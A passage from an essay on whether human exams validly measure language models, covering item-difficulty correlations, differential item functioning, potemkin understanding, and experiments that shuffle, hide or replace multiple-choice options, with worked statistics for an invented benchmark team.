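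Cherian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads*, found almost no relation between the problems children found hard and the ones models got wrong. They used 840 problems from Math Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest that about 30,000 US schoolchildren enter each year. Correlations between the children's success rates and the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 Opus ranged from −0.09 to 0.27, depending on the model and the grade. GPT-4o got 50% of the problems for the oldest pupils right but only 42% of those for first and second graders.

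Pictures probably explain part of this. About 69% of the problems need an image, but the share falls from more than 80% for the youngest children to about half for the oldest. On text-only problems, GPT-4o did better than the average child.

The models in the algebra and contest studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are now history. Much of the contrast between the two results comes from method, though, and would arise with newer models too. Liu and colleagues had 150 attempts per item, which gave them a finely graded success rate. Cherian and colleagues correlated the children's rates with plain right or wrong answers, and that lowers the correlation for any taker. Suppose the children's success rates average 64%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across problems (an invented spread). The answers of one randomly chosen child would then correlate with those rates at only

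0.20 / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.42.

Compared with 0.42, a correlation of 0.27 is a moderate relation, though −0.09 is still none.

The subject also matters. The algebra questions all came from one textbook lesson, where the harder questions may mostly be those with more steps, and extra steps make questions harder for both people and models. A history question can be hard for pupils because few of them were taught the fact. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that models may be more comparable to people in reading than in recalling facts, but their history and economics items also relied more often on pictures, and the models received only descriptions of these.

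### Which wrong options they choose

A good distractor is a wrong answer that a particular mistake leads to. If a price of $100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, the final price is $96, but many people who get the question wrong will choose $100. A model that also chose $100 might share their misconception, whereas one that chose $84 would have made a different mistake.

Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a crude baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every item and split the rest equally among the distractors. Only a few very large models matched students' choices significantly better than the baseline, and only on the Cambridge items for intermediate learners. The models' probabilities were therefore almost no help in predicting which distractors would attract students.

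Models' answers can also resemble people's merely because the models are unsure. *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) compared three models with students at eight socioeconomic levels on Brazil's 2022 ENEM exam. The models did not answer like any of these groups. They seemed closest to the richest students, mainly because those students got more questions right. They seemed most human-like in mathematics and natural sciences, where they did worst and spread their probability over several options. Comparing only which wrong options people and models choose is safer.

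### Comparisons without candidates' answers to each question

Some studies compare models with people without data on how candidates did on individual questions. *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on China's 2024 university entrance exam. It used only models released before the exam, so none could have seen the questions, and 54 experienced teachers marked the written answers without knowing that they came from machines. The researchers fitted the Rasch model, a form of IRT in which items differ only in difficulty, to the models' scores. The fit had an *R*² of about −0.2, worse than guessing the average score every time, because the models' scores hardly fell as questions got harder and varied widely among questions of similar difficulty.

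Lei and colleagues conclude that high scores do not reflect human-like ability. They may be right, but their study cannot show it, because its difficulty values came from ratings by experts and by GPT models. Models judge difficulty poorly, and Wang and colleagues found that this is also true of the newest ones. Lei and colleagues also fitted one curve to all subjects together, which real candidates would fit badly if they were better at some subjects than at others. Plotting candidates' results against the same ratings would have shown how much of the misfit is specific to models.

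Their finding that teachers marked models' answers inconsistently in over 32% of cases is also hard to interpret, because the measure counts marks more than one standard deviation from the average, and about 32% of normally distributed marks always lie that far out.

*LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) collected almost 19,000 questions from Polish national exams. It tested whether four models' scores rose and fell from year to year with candidates' average marks, or with pass rates for vocational exams. The correlations ranged from −0.73 to 0.93. The highest comes from only five years of one exam, so its 95% interval runs from 0.23 to almost 1. Candidates' marks also include open questions that the models did not answer. Even a reliable correlation between yearly averages would not show whether models and people miss the same questions.

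The researchers found a mistake in a 2018 exam by looking for questions where a model gave the official answer a very low probability. The answer key gave "insolvent" as the type of customer a loyalty programme was limited to, but the right answer was "strategic".

### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

None of these comparisons fully separates an odd item from a difference in overall ability. Sühr and colleagues define the required condition, measurement invariance, with a formula from Meredith (1993). If *X* stands for the answers, *ξ* for the construct and *g* for the group, then

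*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* is the distribution of answers. Once we know a taker's level on the construct, learning whether the taker is a person or a model should tell us nothing more about the likely answers. There are weaker versions. In a linear model, the score on item *i* is

*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ.

The weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings *λ*ᵢ to be the same in both groups. A given rise in ability then raises the item score by the same amount in people and models, but one group may still score higher on the item at every level of ability.

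An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if people and models of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly. Testing for DIF requires anchor items, which testers assume work the same way in both groups, to estimate the difference in overall ability. In the Rasch model,

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *θ* − *b*,

where *θ* is ability and *b* is difficulty. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer, measured in logits. Subtracting the anchors' log-odds from an item's log-odds removes *θ* and leaves only the difference in difficulty.

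Suppose the invented team uses ten of its 40 items as anchors and tests the other 30. For simplicity, it treats all members of a group as equally able. The table gives the percentage correct, with log-odds in brackets.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor items | 70% (0.85) | 80% (1.39) |
| Item A | 60% (0.41) | 72% (0.94) |
| Item B | 75% (1.10) | 50% (0.00) |

Models do 12 points better than people on item A because they are stronger overall. The item has no differential item functioning (DIF), since it is about 0.44 logits harder than the anchors for both groups. Item B is 0.25 logits easier than the anchors for people but 1.39 logits harder for models, a shift of 1.64 logits. Models with the same overall ability as these people would get item B right about 37% of the time, compared with 75% for the people.

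With 100 people and 12 models, the standard error of that shift is

√(1/(100 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 1/(12 × 0.5 × 0.5)) = 0.62,

even before allowing for error in the anchors. The 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.9 logits. That would be enough if the team had tested only item B, but it has tested 30 items, and some will show large shifts by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, it should require a shift of about 1.95 logits, so item B remains only a suspect.

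The method cannot detect an advantage that helps models equally on all 40 items, such as being able to spot the correct answer by its length. The anchor items would shift along with the rest, so the calculation would count the advantage as ability.

DIF can be large even when every test taker is a language model. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 small open models the same questions in several languages. One set had 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the other had 400 MMLU questions in seven. For each language, they used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and tested the others for DIF relative to English.

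On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items showed significant DIF, though in Swahili 69% of the MMLU items did. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 on MMLU. Together, these correspond to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, or about 38 points for the items with significant DIF. Part of the overall average is noise, because shifts in either direction count as positive and cannot cancel out.

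The order of difficulty also changed with the language. The rank correlation of item difficulties between two languages averaged 0.50 in mathematics and 0.52 on MMLU, close to the upper end of the range Säuberli and colleagues found between models and students. A correlation of 0.5 is low for two groups of pupils taking the same test, but among models, translation alone can produce a correlation that low.

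### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that unusual errors can undermine an exam as a test of understanding. Exams work for people, they say, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one or two questions will expose it.

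In the formal version, an interpretation *f* sorts every possible example of a concept into valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people may hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*. A person who answers every question in *S* correctly therefore has the correct interpretation, which is how exam questions are supposed to work.

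Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ. If this set contains a wrong interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S*, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. They prove that keystones are valid for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that exams are valid for models only if models' misunderstandings mirror people's. The formal argument does not establish this, because an exam would still work if models misunderstood concepts in ways no person would, as long as its questions caught those misunderstandings too.

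In the first experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept. When judging whether a given example fitted, they were wrong about 28% of the time, which was reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing.

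Another test measured consistency by having nine models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then judge, in a separate query, whether what they had written was an example. Inconsistency averaged 0.22 on the same scale and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The researchers also had models write five questions related to each MMLU question they had answered correctly, answer the new questions, and grade those answers along with some deliberately wrong ones. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, a scaled rate of 0.62.

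Mancoridis and colleagues call the 0.62 a lower bound because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But this assumes that every mismatch comes from a misunderstood concept. An arithmetic slip or a badly worded question would also cause one.

They raise and answer two objections. The first is that a definition alone is a weak test of understanding, and a teacher might also want to see a student use the concept a few times. So they repeated the analysis for concepts on which a model had also classified several examples correctly, and performance on further examples improved only modestly. The second is that the tasks might be too hard for people. They reply with examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make.

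The second reply is weak because the study never tested people on the tasks, although its argument depends on a difference between people and models. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might also misjudge whether an online post shows it. Without a human failure rate for comparison, a rate of 40% shows that these models applied concepts unreliably, but not that they did so in a way people don't. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often.

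Mancoridis and colleagues concede that a model scoring 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source, but they question what that score implies about its performance on other tasks.

### Whether to stop using human tests for models

Sühr and colleagues propose that researchers stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones for it. The calibration of test items on people may not hold for models, and the trait being measured may not exist in models in the same form. Extraversion, for example, is a pattern psychologists found in how people behave towards one another, and models' behaviour may not vary in the same way.

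They also object that people accept weak evidence of similarity. In one human sample, average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a 1-to-5 scale. Because such questionnaires score some items in reverse, a model that picks the same option every time can score near the middle and look human. Exams are less prone to this problem, because a model that always picks option C on a four-option test will get only about 25%.

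New tests would still face some of these difficulties. Calibrating a test requires a representative sample of test takers, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined one for models. The Open LLM Leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are versions of a few base models. Researchers also disagree about whether a model is like one person or a whole population. Säuberli and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with a population of students, while Cherian and colleagues treated a model as a single contestant.

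One reply to Sühr and colleagues is that an exam can predict success at a task even if models and people fail for different reasons. For instance, MedQA scores partly predicted models' results on clinical tasks, and establishing this didn't require showing that models make the same mistakes as medical students. But evidence of this kind has to come from testing models, not from how well the exam has predicted applicants' performance.

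Most of the criticism does not undermine the ranking and level claims either, because they concern only models' scores. If the team runs both tests on its models, neither claim requires an item to work the same way for people and models. The level claim does require this if the team infers the gap in level from a trial with people. In the invented pilot, people scored nine points higher on the imitations than on the real items, and the same gap would hold for models only if the two sets of items had no DIF relative to each other.

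Sühr and colleagues accept that leaderboards are useful for comparing models, but object to calling the results measurements. They warn that measurement invariance can fail between models too. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law could raise a model's average substantially without making the model more intelligent in general.

Their case is strongest against the ability claim, that a score means the same thing for a model as for a person. Even that claim doesn't strictly require human-like errors. A model that is good at algebra might still fail easy questions because it misreads diagrams, an error few pupils would make. It would still be good at algebra, but its total score would be a poor guide to which questions it can handle.

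### What 40 items can reveal

All these checks require knowing which option each person chose on each item. Brazil publishes anonymised answers for every ENEM candidate, but most boards release summaries at best, and no board has answers to newly written imitations. Those answers would have to come from the hypothetical pilot, in which 100 people answer each item. The team can save every volunteer's full set of answers, instead of only the totals, at no extra cost.

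With 40 items, a correlation of 0.50 between item difficulty for people and for models has a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.70. That is clearly below the correlation of about 0.92 expected between two random halves of the volunteers, assuming that the true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. It is harder to tell whether the imitation questions behave like the real ones. If the correlation was 0.50 for the 40 real questions in the pilot, the correlation for the imitations would differ significantly only if it was below about 0.09 or above 0.76.

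Person-fit analysis can detect only very unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. Suppose people as able as a given model would get each of the ten easiest items right 95% of the time. A model that matched them would miss three or more of those items about 1% of the time, but with 12 such models there is a 13% chance that at least one would, so it would take four errors to be convincing.

The team can pool the models' wrong answers across items. If the 12 models average 70%, they will give 144 wrong answers. If they chose among the wrong options at random, about 48 of those answers would match the wrong option that people chose most often on the same item. A count of 80 would suggest that models and people share some misconceptions. Related models tend to repeat each other's errors, though, so the evidence would be weaker than if the 144 answers were independent.

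Differential item functioning (DIF) is the hardest to detect. Running 100 small, cheap open models instead of 12 would lower the smallest detectable shift in difficulty from about two logits to one, but a question that is unusually hard or easy for small models may not be so for the leading ones. The leading models make too few errors to analyse. If a model scores 39 out of 40, the team's most useful step is to reread the question it missed and check the answer key.

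## Experiments that change the answer format

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends partly on the options. A format effect is the part of a score that comes from how testers ask a question and collect the answer, not from the construct. Experiments measure format effects directly by giving models the same questions in another format, whereas the correlations in the multitrait-multimethod table give indirect evidence of them.

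### How options can raise or lower a score

The options in a multiple-choice question can give the answer away. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a science question about how to demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the options and correctly chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which was wrong.

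A test taker can also rule out clearly wrong options or work backwards from the answer choices. If a question asks which number satisfies *x*³ − 4*x* = 15 and offers 2, 3, 4 and 5, the test taker can find the answer, 3, by trying each number instead of using algebra.

Human candidates also eliminate options and work backwards from them, so scores on a multiple-choice exam reflect some skill at doing this. An imitation should preserve that by using the same number of options and equally good distractors. The match will still be imperfect because exam candidates have little time to check every option, while models usually have enough. Exam boards also edit out obvious cues to the answer, so an amateur imitation may contain more of them than the exam does.

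*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that answer options often help models with formal reasoning but can lower reasoning models' scores on theory-of-mind tasks, which ask what someone else believes or intends. The paper suggests that models look for an option that seems to match and so pick a distractor.

A model that is unsure may favour a certain letter or position, which has little to do with how people take exams. People who guess may also have a favourite letter, but this gains them nothing on average if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters.

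A model may also fail to return a readable answer, which for people happens only through slips such as marking the wrong box. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that testers traditionally read only the first token of a model's response, which is unreliable for models that answer in sentences. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges. On one set of 400 questions, Llama 3.1 8B returned a readable letter for only 202, and 42.6% of those answers were right. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong would lower its score to 21.5%. DeepSeek R1 failed mostly because it ran out of tokens. It did not reach a letter 13.1% of the time with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and 1.9% with 4,096. Reported scores should therefore include the number of unreadable answers and how they were counted.

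### Shuffling the options

Reordering the options isolates a model's preference for a letter or position, because the content stays the same. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models on three benchmarks. On MMLU, they moved every right answer to the same position and compared the scores.

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
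|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With every right answer at A, llama-30B beats GPT-3.5 Turbo, although it is 14 points behind in the original order.

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows how the order of the options can affect whether a model answers a question correctly. Phi-3-mini, a small model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A in all four orders of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three orders it gave "heat" a probability of 0.32 to 0.44, so its probabilities seem to have partly reflected the correct answer, but its bias toward A was stronger.

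The preference could be for the letter or for the place in the list. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out its chosen option, most of the bias disappeared, so they concluded that the letters were the main cause. Ovcharov found a different pattern in newer models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoiding the first option about equally often whether its label was a Latin letter, a Cyrillic letter or a digit. The order of the implausible options can also matter. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), which used questions with 20 options, rearranging only the options the model had practically ruled out changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 6.0% of Gemma 4 12B's.

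Shuffling the answer options affects strong reasoning models much less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from older LSAT papers and 77 from an April 2025 paper too recent for the models to have seen. None of the eight models' scores changed significantly on either set. GPT-5, for instance, scored 98.8% on the older papers in the original order and 98.7% after shuffling. For the six larger models, between 0.5% and 6.2% of answers to the older questions switched from right to wrong or the reverse. For the two small models, 25% to 30% did.

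Those two small models often changed their answers even without shuffling. Over five runs of the same questions in the same order, one model gave the same answer every time to only 35% of the questions, and the other to only 45%. To find out how many changes come from shuffling, a tester has to know how many occur without it.

Reasoning models can still have position preferences, but these rarely show when a model answers 98% of the questions correctly. Ovcharov hid the questions, so that Sonnet 4.6 often had to guess, and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. The model was right 12% of the time when that option came first and 65% when it came last.

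A single random shuffle is also a weak test of position preference. A model that always answers A will get about a quarter of the items right in any random order, so its total will hardly change. The invented team should instead run its 40 items in four orders, so that each item's right answer appears once at each of A, B, C and D, and compare the four scores. Their average is largely free of position preference.

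### Hiding the question

If a model sees only the options, any success above chance must come from the options or from memory. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models did significantly better than they would have by always choosing the most common correct letter.

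One experiment tested whether models could answer without seeing the question because they had memorized the items. The prompt included the question but listed the right answer as all four options, so a model that didn't remember the item couldn't name the right letter except by guessing. The models scored about as well as someone who always picks the most common letter, which is some evidence against word-for-word memory. The highest score without the question was 58.5%, for a Llama 2 model on HellaSwag. Of the three benchmarks, only HellaSwag had right answers written by people and wrong ones written by a machine, so the difference in style may have given the answers away.

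Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right answer from the options alone. On options it had not seen in training, it got 39% right on MMLU and 61% on YourBench's machine-written version of MMLU. An imitation benchmark written by a language model may therefore have options that give away more answers than the original's do. The result shows that these cues exist, but not that a model without this training would use them.

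#### Filtering out the items that leak

Ovcharov studied the obvious repair of deleting the items that a model can answer without the question. The Ukrainian exam for judges has 11,990 usable items with four options each. Claude Haiku 4.5 was given only the options, in eight random orders per item, and chose correctly 38.3% of the time. Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku got right in five or more of the eight trials, along with nine for which it gave too few readable answers. Haiku scored only 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items when given the options alone.

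Other models then tried the remaining options. A raw score is hard to interpret here because of position preferences, so Ovcharov calculated what each model's habits alone would earn:

expected score = Σ (share of answers at a position × share of right answers at that position).

The table compares this with the actual scores of five models.

| Model | Score without the question | Expected from position habits | Excess |
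|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 points |

Llama 3.1 8B seems to beat chance, but it chose A on 92% of the questions, and A was right on 29% of them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly used information in the options that Haiku had not, so filtering with Haiku did not remove all the clues available to stronger models.

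The public exam's questions might have been in the newer models' training data. To check, Ovcharov hid one distractor at a time and asked models to reproduce its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close in 8.6% of cases. But with the question text removed, it answered those questions no better than the rest, so memory doesn't seem to explain its success.

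The same test on LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, produced no sign of leaks. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on its four-option questions, just below chance. Their options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

#### Whether success without the question is a fault

A model may find the right option by legitimate means even without seeing the question. In the 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues ran 12 models on three benchmarks and read 180 explanations that three of the models gave for their choices on grade-school science questions. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the hidden question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of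 the time if it chose a wrong one. The researchers compare this to students making educated guesses from partial knowledge.

Such explanations may not show how a model chose, although these passed several checks for consistency with the models' answers. The defence is still plausible for subjects in which an option can be true or false on its own. One option in the judges' exam says that a child may carry out "minor everyday transactions", and another says "various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of Ukraine's civil code, so someone who knows the code could recognise it without seeing the question. That would show legal knowledge but not the ability to apply the law to a case. Ovcharov did not test any people, so nobody knows how well a lawyer would do.

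The defence is much weaker for the invented benchmark, which tests quantitative reasoning. A model given only the options 12, −12, 24 and 7, for example, cannot deduce anything about the problem, but it may choose 12 because −12 and 24 look like altered versions of it.

#### Eighteen right answers out of 40

Suppose the invented team hides its questions and one model still gets 18 of the 40 right. A model that guessed would average 10 and would get 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time. If 12 models all guessed, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one got 18 or more. The team should spread the right answers evenly over the four letters, because a model that always chose B would also get 18 if B were right 18 times.

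After correction for guessing, the model seems to have worked out about 11 answers from the options alone, which suggests a problem with those items. The other seven would be lucky guesses. The team shouldn't subtract 11 from the model's ordinary score, because the model might have solved those items from the questions when it could see them.

To find the faulty items, the team could repeat the test with the answer options in eight different orders, as Ovcharov did. A model that guessed independently each time would get five or more of the eight right on only about 3% of items. But a model might consistently choose the same option for no good reason, and on about a quarter of such items it would be right in all eight orders. The team should therefore run models from several companies and start with the items that most of them get right.

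The source exam's own questions are the best standard for judging the total. If the model also gets 45 of the 100 exam questions right without seeing them, the imitation may have copied the exam's weaknesses. If it gets 27, the imitation probably gives away more answers than the exam does, although the margin of error on that 18-point gap is also about 18 points. Memorization could raise the exam score if the questions are public.

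When the team rewrites distractors, it should test the new versions on models that were not used in the rewriting. Ovcharov replaced the distractors in 197 questions with correct answers to other questions, so every option stated real law. When Sonnet 4.6 saw only the options, its score fell from 38.6% with the original distractors to 16.8% with the new ones. The new score is well below chance, so the options still carried information about the answer, and a model could exploit it by avoiding the option that looked most plausible.

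### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

Another experiment replaces the right answer with "none of the others", so a model can no longer succeed by recognising familiar wording and has to reject every other option. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, applied this change to 13,346 MMLU questions and to 950 from UNED's unpublished entrance exam. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. On average, models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the entrance exam.

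Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on memory, partly because scores fell more on the public questions than on the private ones. Memory probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% is far below chance. The model was avoiding the new option, "none of the others", which the researchers point out is usually wrong in the tests that models have seen.

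In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues made the same change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was now right in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

| Model | Original | Changed | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
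| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions because the clinical reasoning is unchanged, but the changed version requires a stricter judgement. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, so a test taker can answer the original by finding the best of four options. In the changed version, the test taker has to decide that the best remaining option isn't good enough. Doctors might do worse on it too, but neither study tested people.

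The clinician found "none of the others" clearly right in only 68 of 100 medical questions after it replaced the answer, so making the same replacement automatically in thousands of questions will produce some faulty ones. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a program to exclude questions with incompatible options, such as "all of the above", but such a program cannot detect a distractor that is partly right.

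Another weakness is that the new option is always correct, so a model that always chose it would score 100%. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) avoided this by adding the option to every question and making it correct in only one of every *k* questions, where *k* is the number of options. One of the reasoning models tested, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, chose the option in 58% of the questions where it was correct and in about 6% of the others. This model had no strong bias toward the option, but it often chose a wrong answer when the right one was missing.

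The scores of the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell least in both the medical study and the MMLU results, although the MMLU test used the smaller 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Newer models' scores may fall even less. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all correctly answered more than 95% of the questions on Japan's national medical exam. But those questions were in the ordinary format, so the results do not show how the models would perform with a missing answer.

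### Removing the options

Taking the options away and grading a written answer prevents elimination and working backwards, and nearly eliminates lucky guesses. Raman and colleagues compared the two formats for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They measured how much a model gains from the options beyond guessing:

*E* = *A*(options) − [*A*(written) + (1 − *A*(written)) / *k*],

where *A* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. A model that gets 60% right in writing should get 70% with four options if it guesses whenever it doesn't know. If it actually gets 85%, *E* is 15 points.

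Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without, far more than guessing could add. Solving the problem slightly wrongly and then picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

Much of the gain depended on when the models saw the options. When a model reasoned before seeing the options and then had to pick one immediately, its multiple-choice score was a good guide to its written score. A small team could limit the gain this way with little effort, but only for models that can answer without further reasoning. Many reasoning models will reason again once they see the options.

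Some of the gap may be due to grading. Raman and colleagues used a program to compare answers with the key. They kept only questions whose official answer the program could read, but it might still reject a correct answer worded differently from the key.

Later studies found smaller gaps. In May 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reported that six models got 86.9% of 150 questions about the news right with five options and 70% to 71% without options, depending on the grader. The main comparisons between the models held in both formats. Models that got 70% right in writing would have reached 76% with five options just by guessing on the rest.

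Scores on written answers also depend more on a correct key than multiple-choice scores do. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared multiple-choice and computed answers to the same problems. An audit found faults in 19 of the 67 problem templates, and removing those templates raised scores by 6 to 18 points on computed answers but only 2 to 6 on multiple choice. When the right number isn't among the options, a model can still pick the one the key wrongly marks as correct. A team that doesn't check its key could mistake such errors for an effect of the format.

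#### Grading written answers

Chandak and colleagues argue that grading is no longer a serious obstacle. In their method, answer matching, a second model receives the question, the official answer and the response, and checks whether the response matches the official answer. They measured how closely several grading methods agreed with correct grades, using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On hard mathematics problems, answer matching by a very small model reached 0.97. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, reached 0.72 when it judged the responses without the official answer. Multiple-choice results for the same problems reached only 0.26.

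On two benchmarks with answers in ordinary language, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (hard graduate-level science questions), the best matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

Multiple choice may still suit an imitation benchmark, despite its low figure. Chandak and colleagues wanted to measure how well models produce answers of their own, whereas a team that imitates a multiple-choice exam wants to reproduce the exam's results, including whatever candidates gain from the options.

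The researchers did not test whether a model could get undeserved marks from answer matching by giving vague answers or several answers at once. Many questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", also cannot be answered without their options. More than half of the questions failed the researchers' check that each had a single, specific answer, and the rest leaned more towards science and mathematics. If only half of the invented team's items passed such a check, 20 would be left for the comparison. The team should therefore, from the start, write questions that can be answered without options.

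### Why changes in ranking matter more than lower scores

Nearly all these experiments lower scores, but a lower score is weak evidence against a benchmark. Written questions are harder for people too, and questions with a missing answer very likely are as well. If a change makes the items harder for everyone, the drop in scores doesn't show that the original items measured the wrong thing.

A change in the order of the models is more serious. If both formats measure the same ability, they should rank the models in the same order, apart from chance. A change too large to be chance means that at least one format measures something else, and the ranking claim depends on which format the team chose.

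In the medical results, the ranking of the models barely changed even though scores fell by up to 38 points. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 kept their order, one was tied in the original format, and two swapped places. The models in each pair that swapped were within three questions of each other in both formats.

The change on MMLU was larger. By the published scores, the rank correlation between the original English questions and the "none of the others" version is about 0.81 across 16 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 14 points ahead of DeepSeek-R1-70B on the original questions and 20 points behind on the changed ones. The test has more than 13,000 questions, so chance cannot explain this reversal. Chandak and colleagues also found statistically significant changes in rank after removing the answer options. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while several GPT models rose.

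Such a reversal doesn't show which format is at fault. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have relied more on recognising familiar answers, or it may have had a stronger bias against choosing "none of the others". If the source exam uses ordinary options, the ranking from the original questions is also more relevant to the ranking claim, even if the changed questions test reasoning better.

Score drops of different sizes are not enough to show a problem either, because guessing alone can produce them. Suppose one model knows 90% of the answers and another knows 40%, and both guess the rest when given four options. They will score 92.5% and 55% with the options, and 90% and 40% when they must write their answers. The stronger model drops by 2.5 points and the weaker by 15. *AbductionBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when models could select several options instead of exactly one. A Qwen model with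 27 billion parameters lost 4 points, and one with 2 billion lost 28.

The level claim is an exception because it is about the scores themselves. If the source exam requires written answers and the imitation is multiple-choice, a format effect of 15 points makes the model's reported score 15 points too high.

### Testing the same 40 items in two formats

The invented team can run its own experiment by giving its 12 models all 40 items, both with and without answer options. Using the same items in both formats removes differences in content. A separate session for each question keeps a model from seeing the options before it has to write an answer. Several runs in each format would reduce the effect of random variation.

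The experiment produces 480 written answers per run. A program can check most numerical answers, and people could grade the whole set in about a day, at about a minute per answer. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. If the team uses answer matching, a person should check a sample from each model, because a grader that misgrades one model's style can change the ranking, while errors that affect all models equally rarely do.

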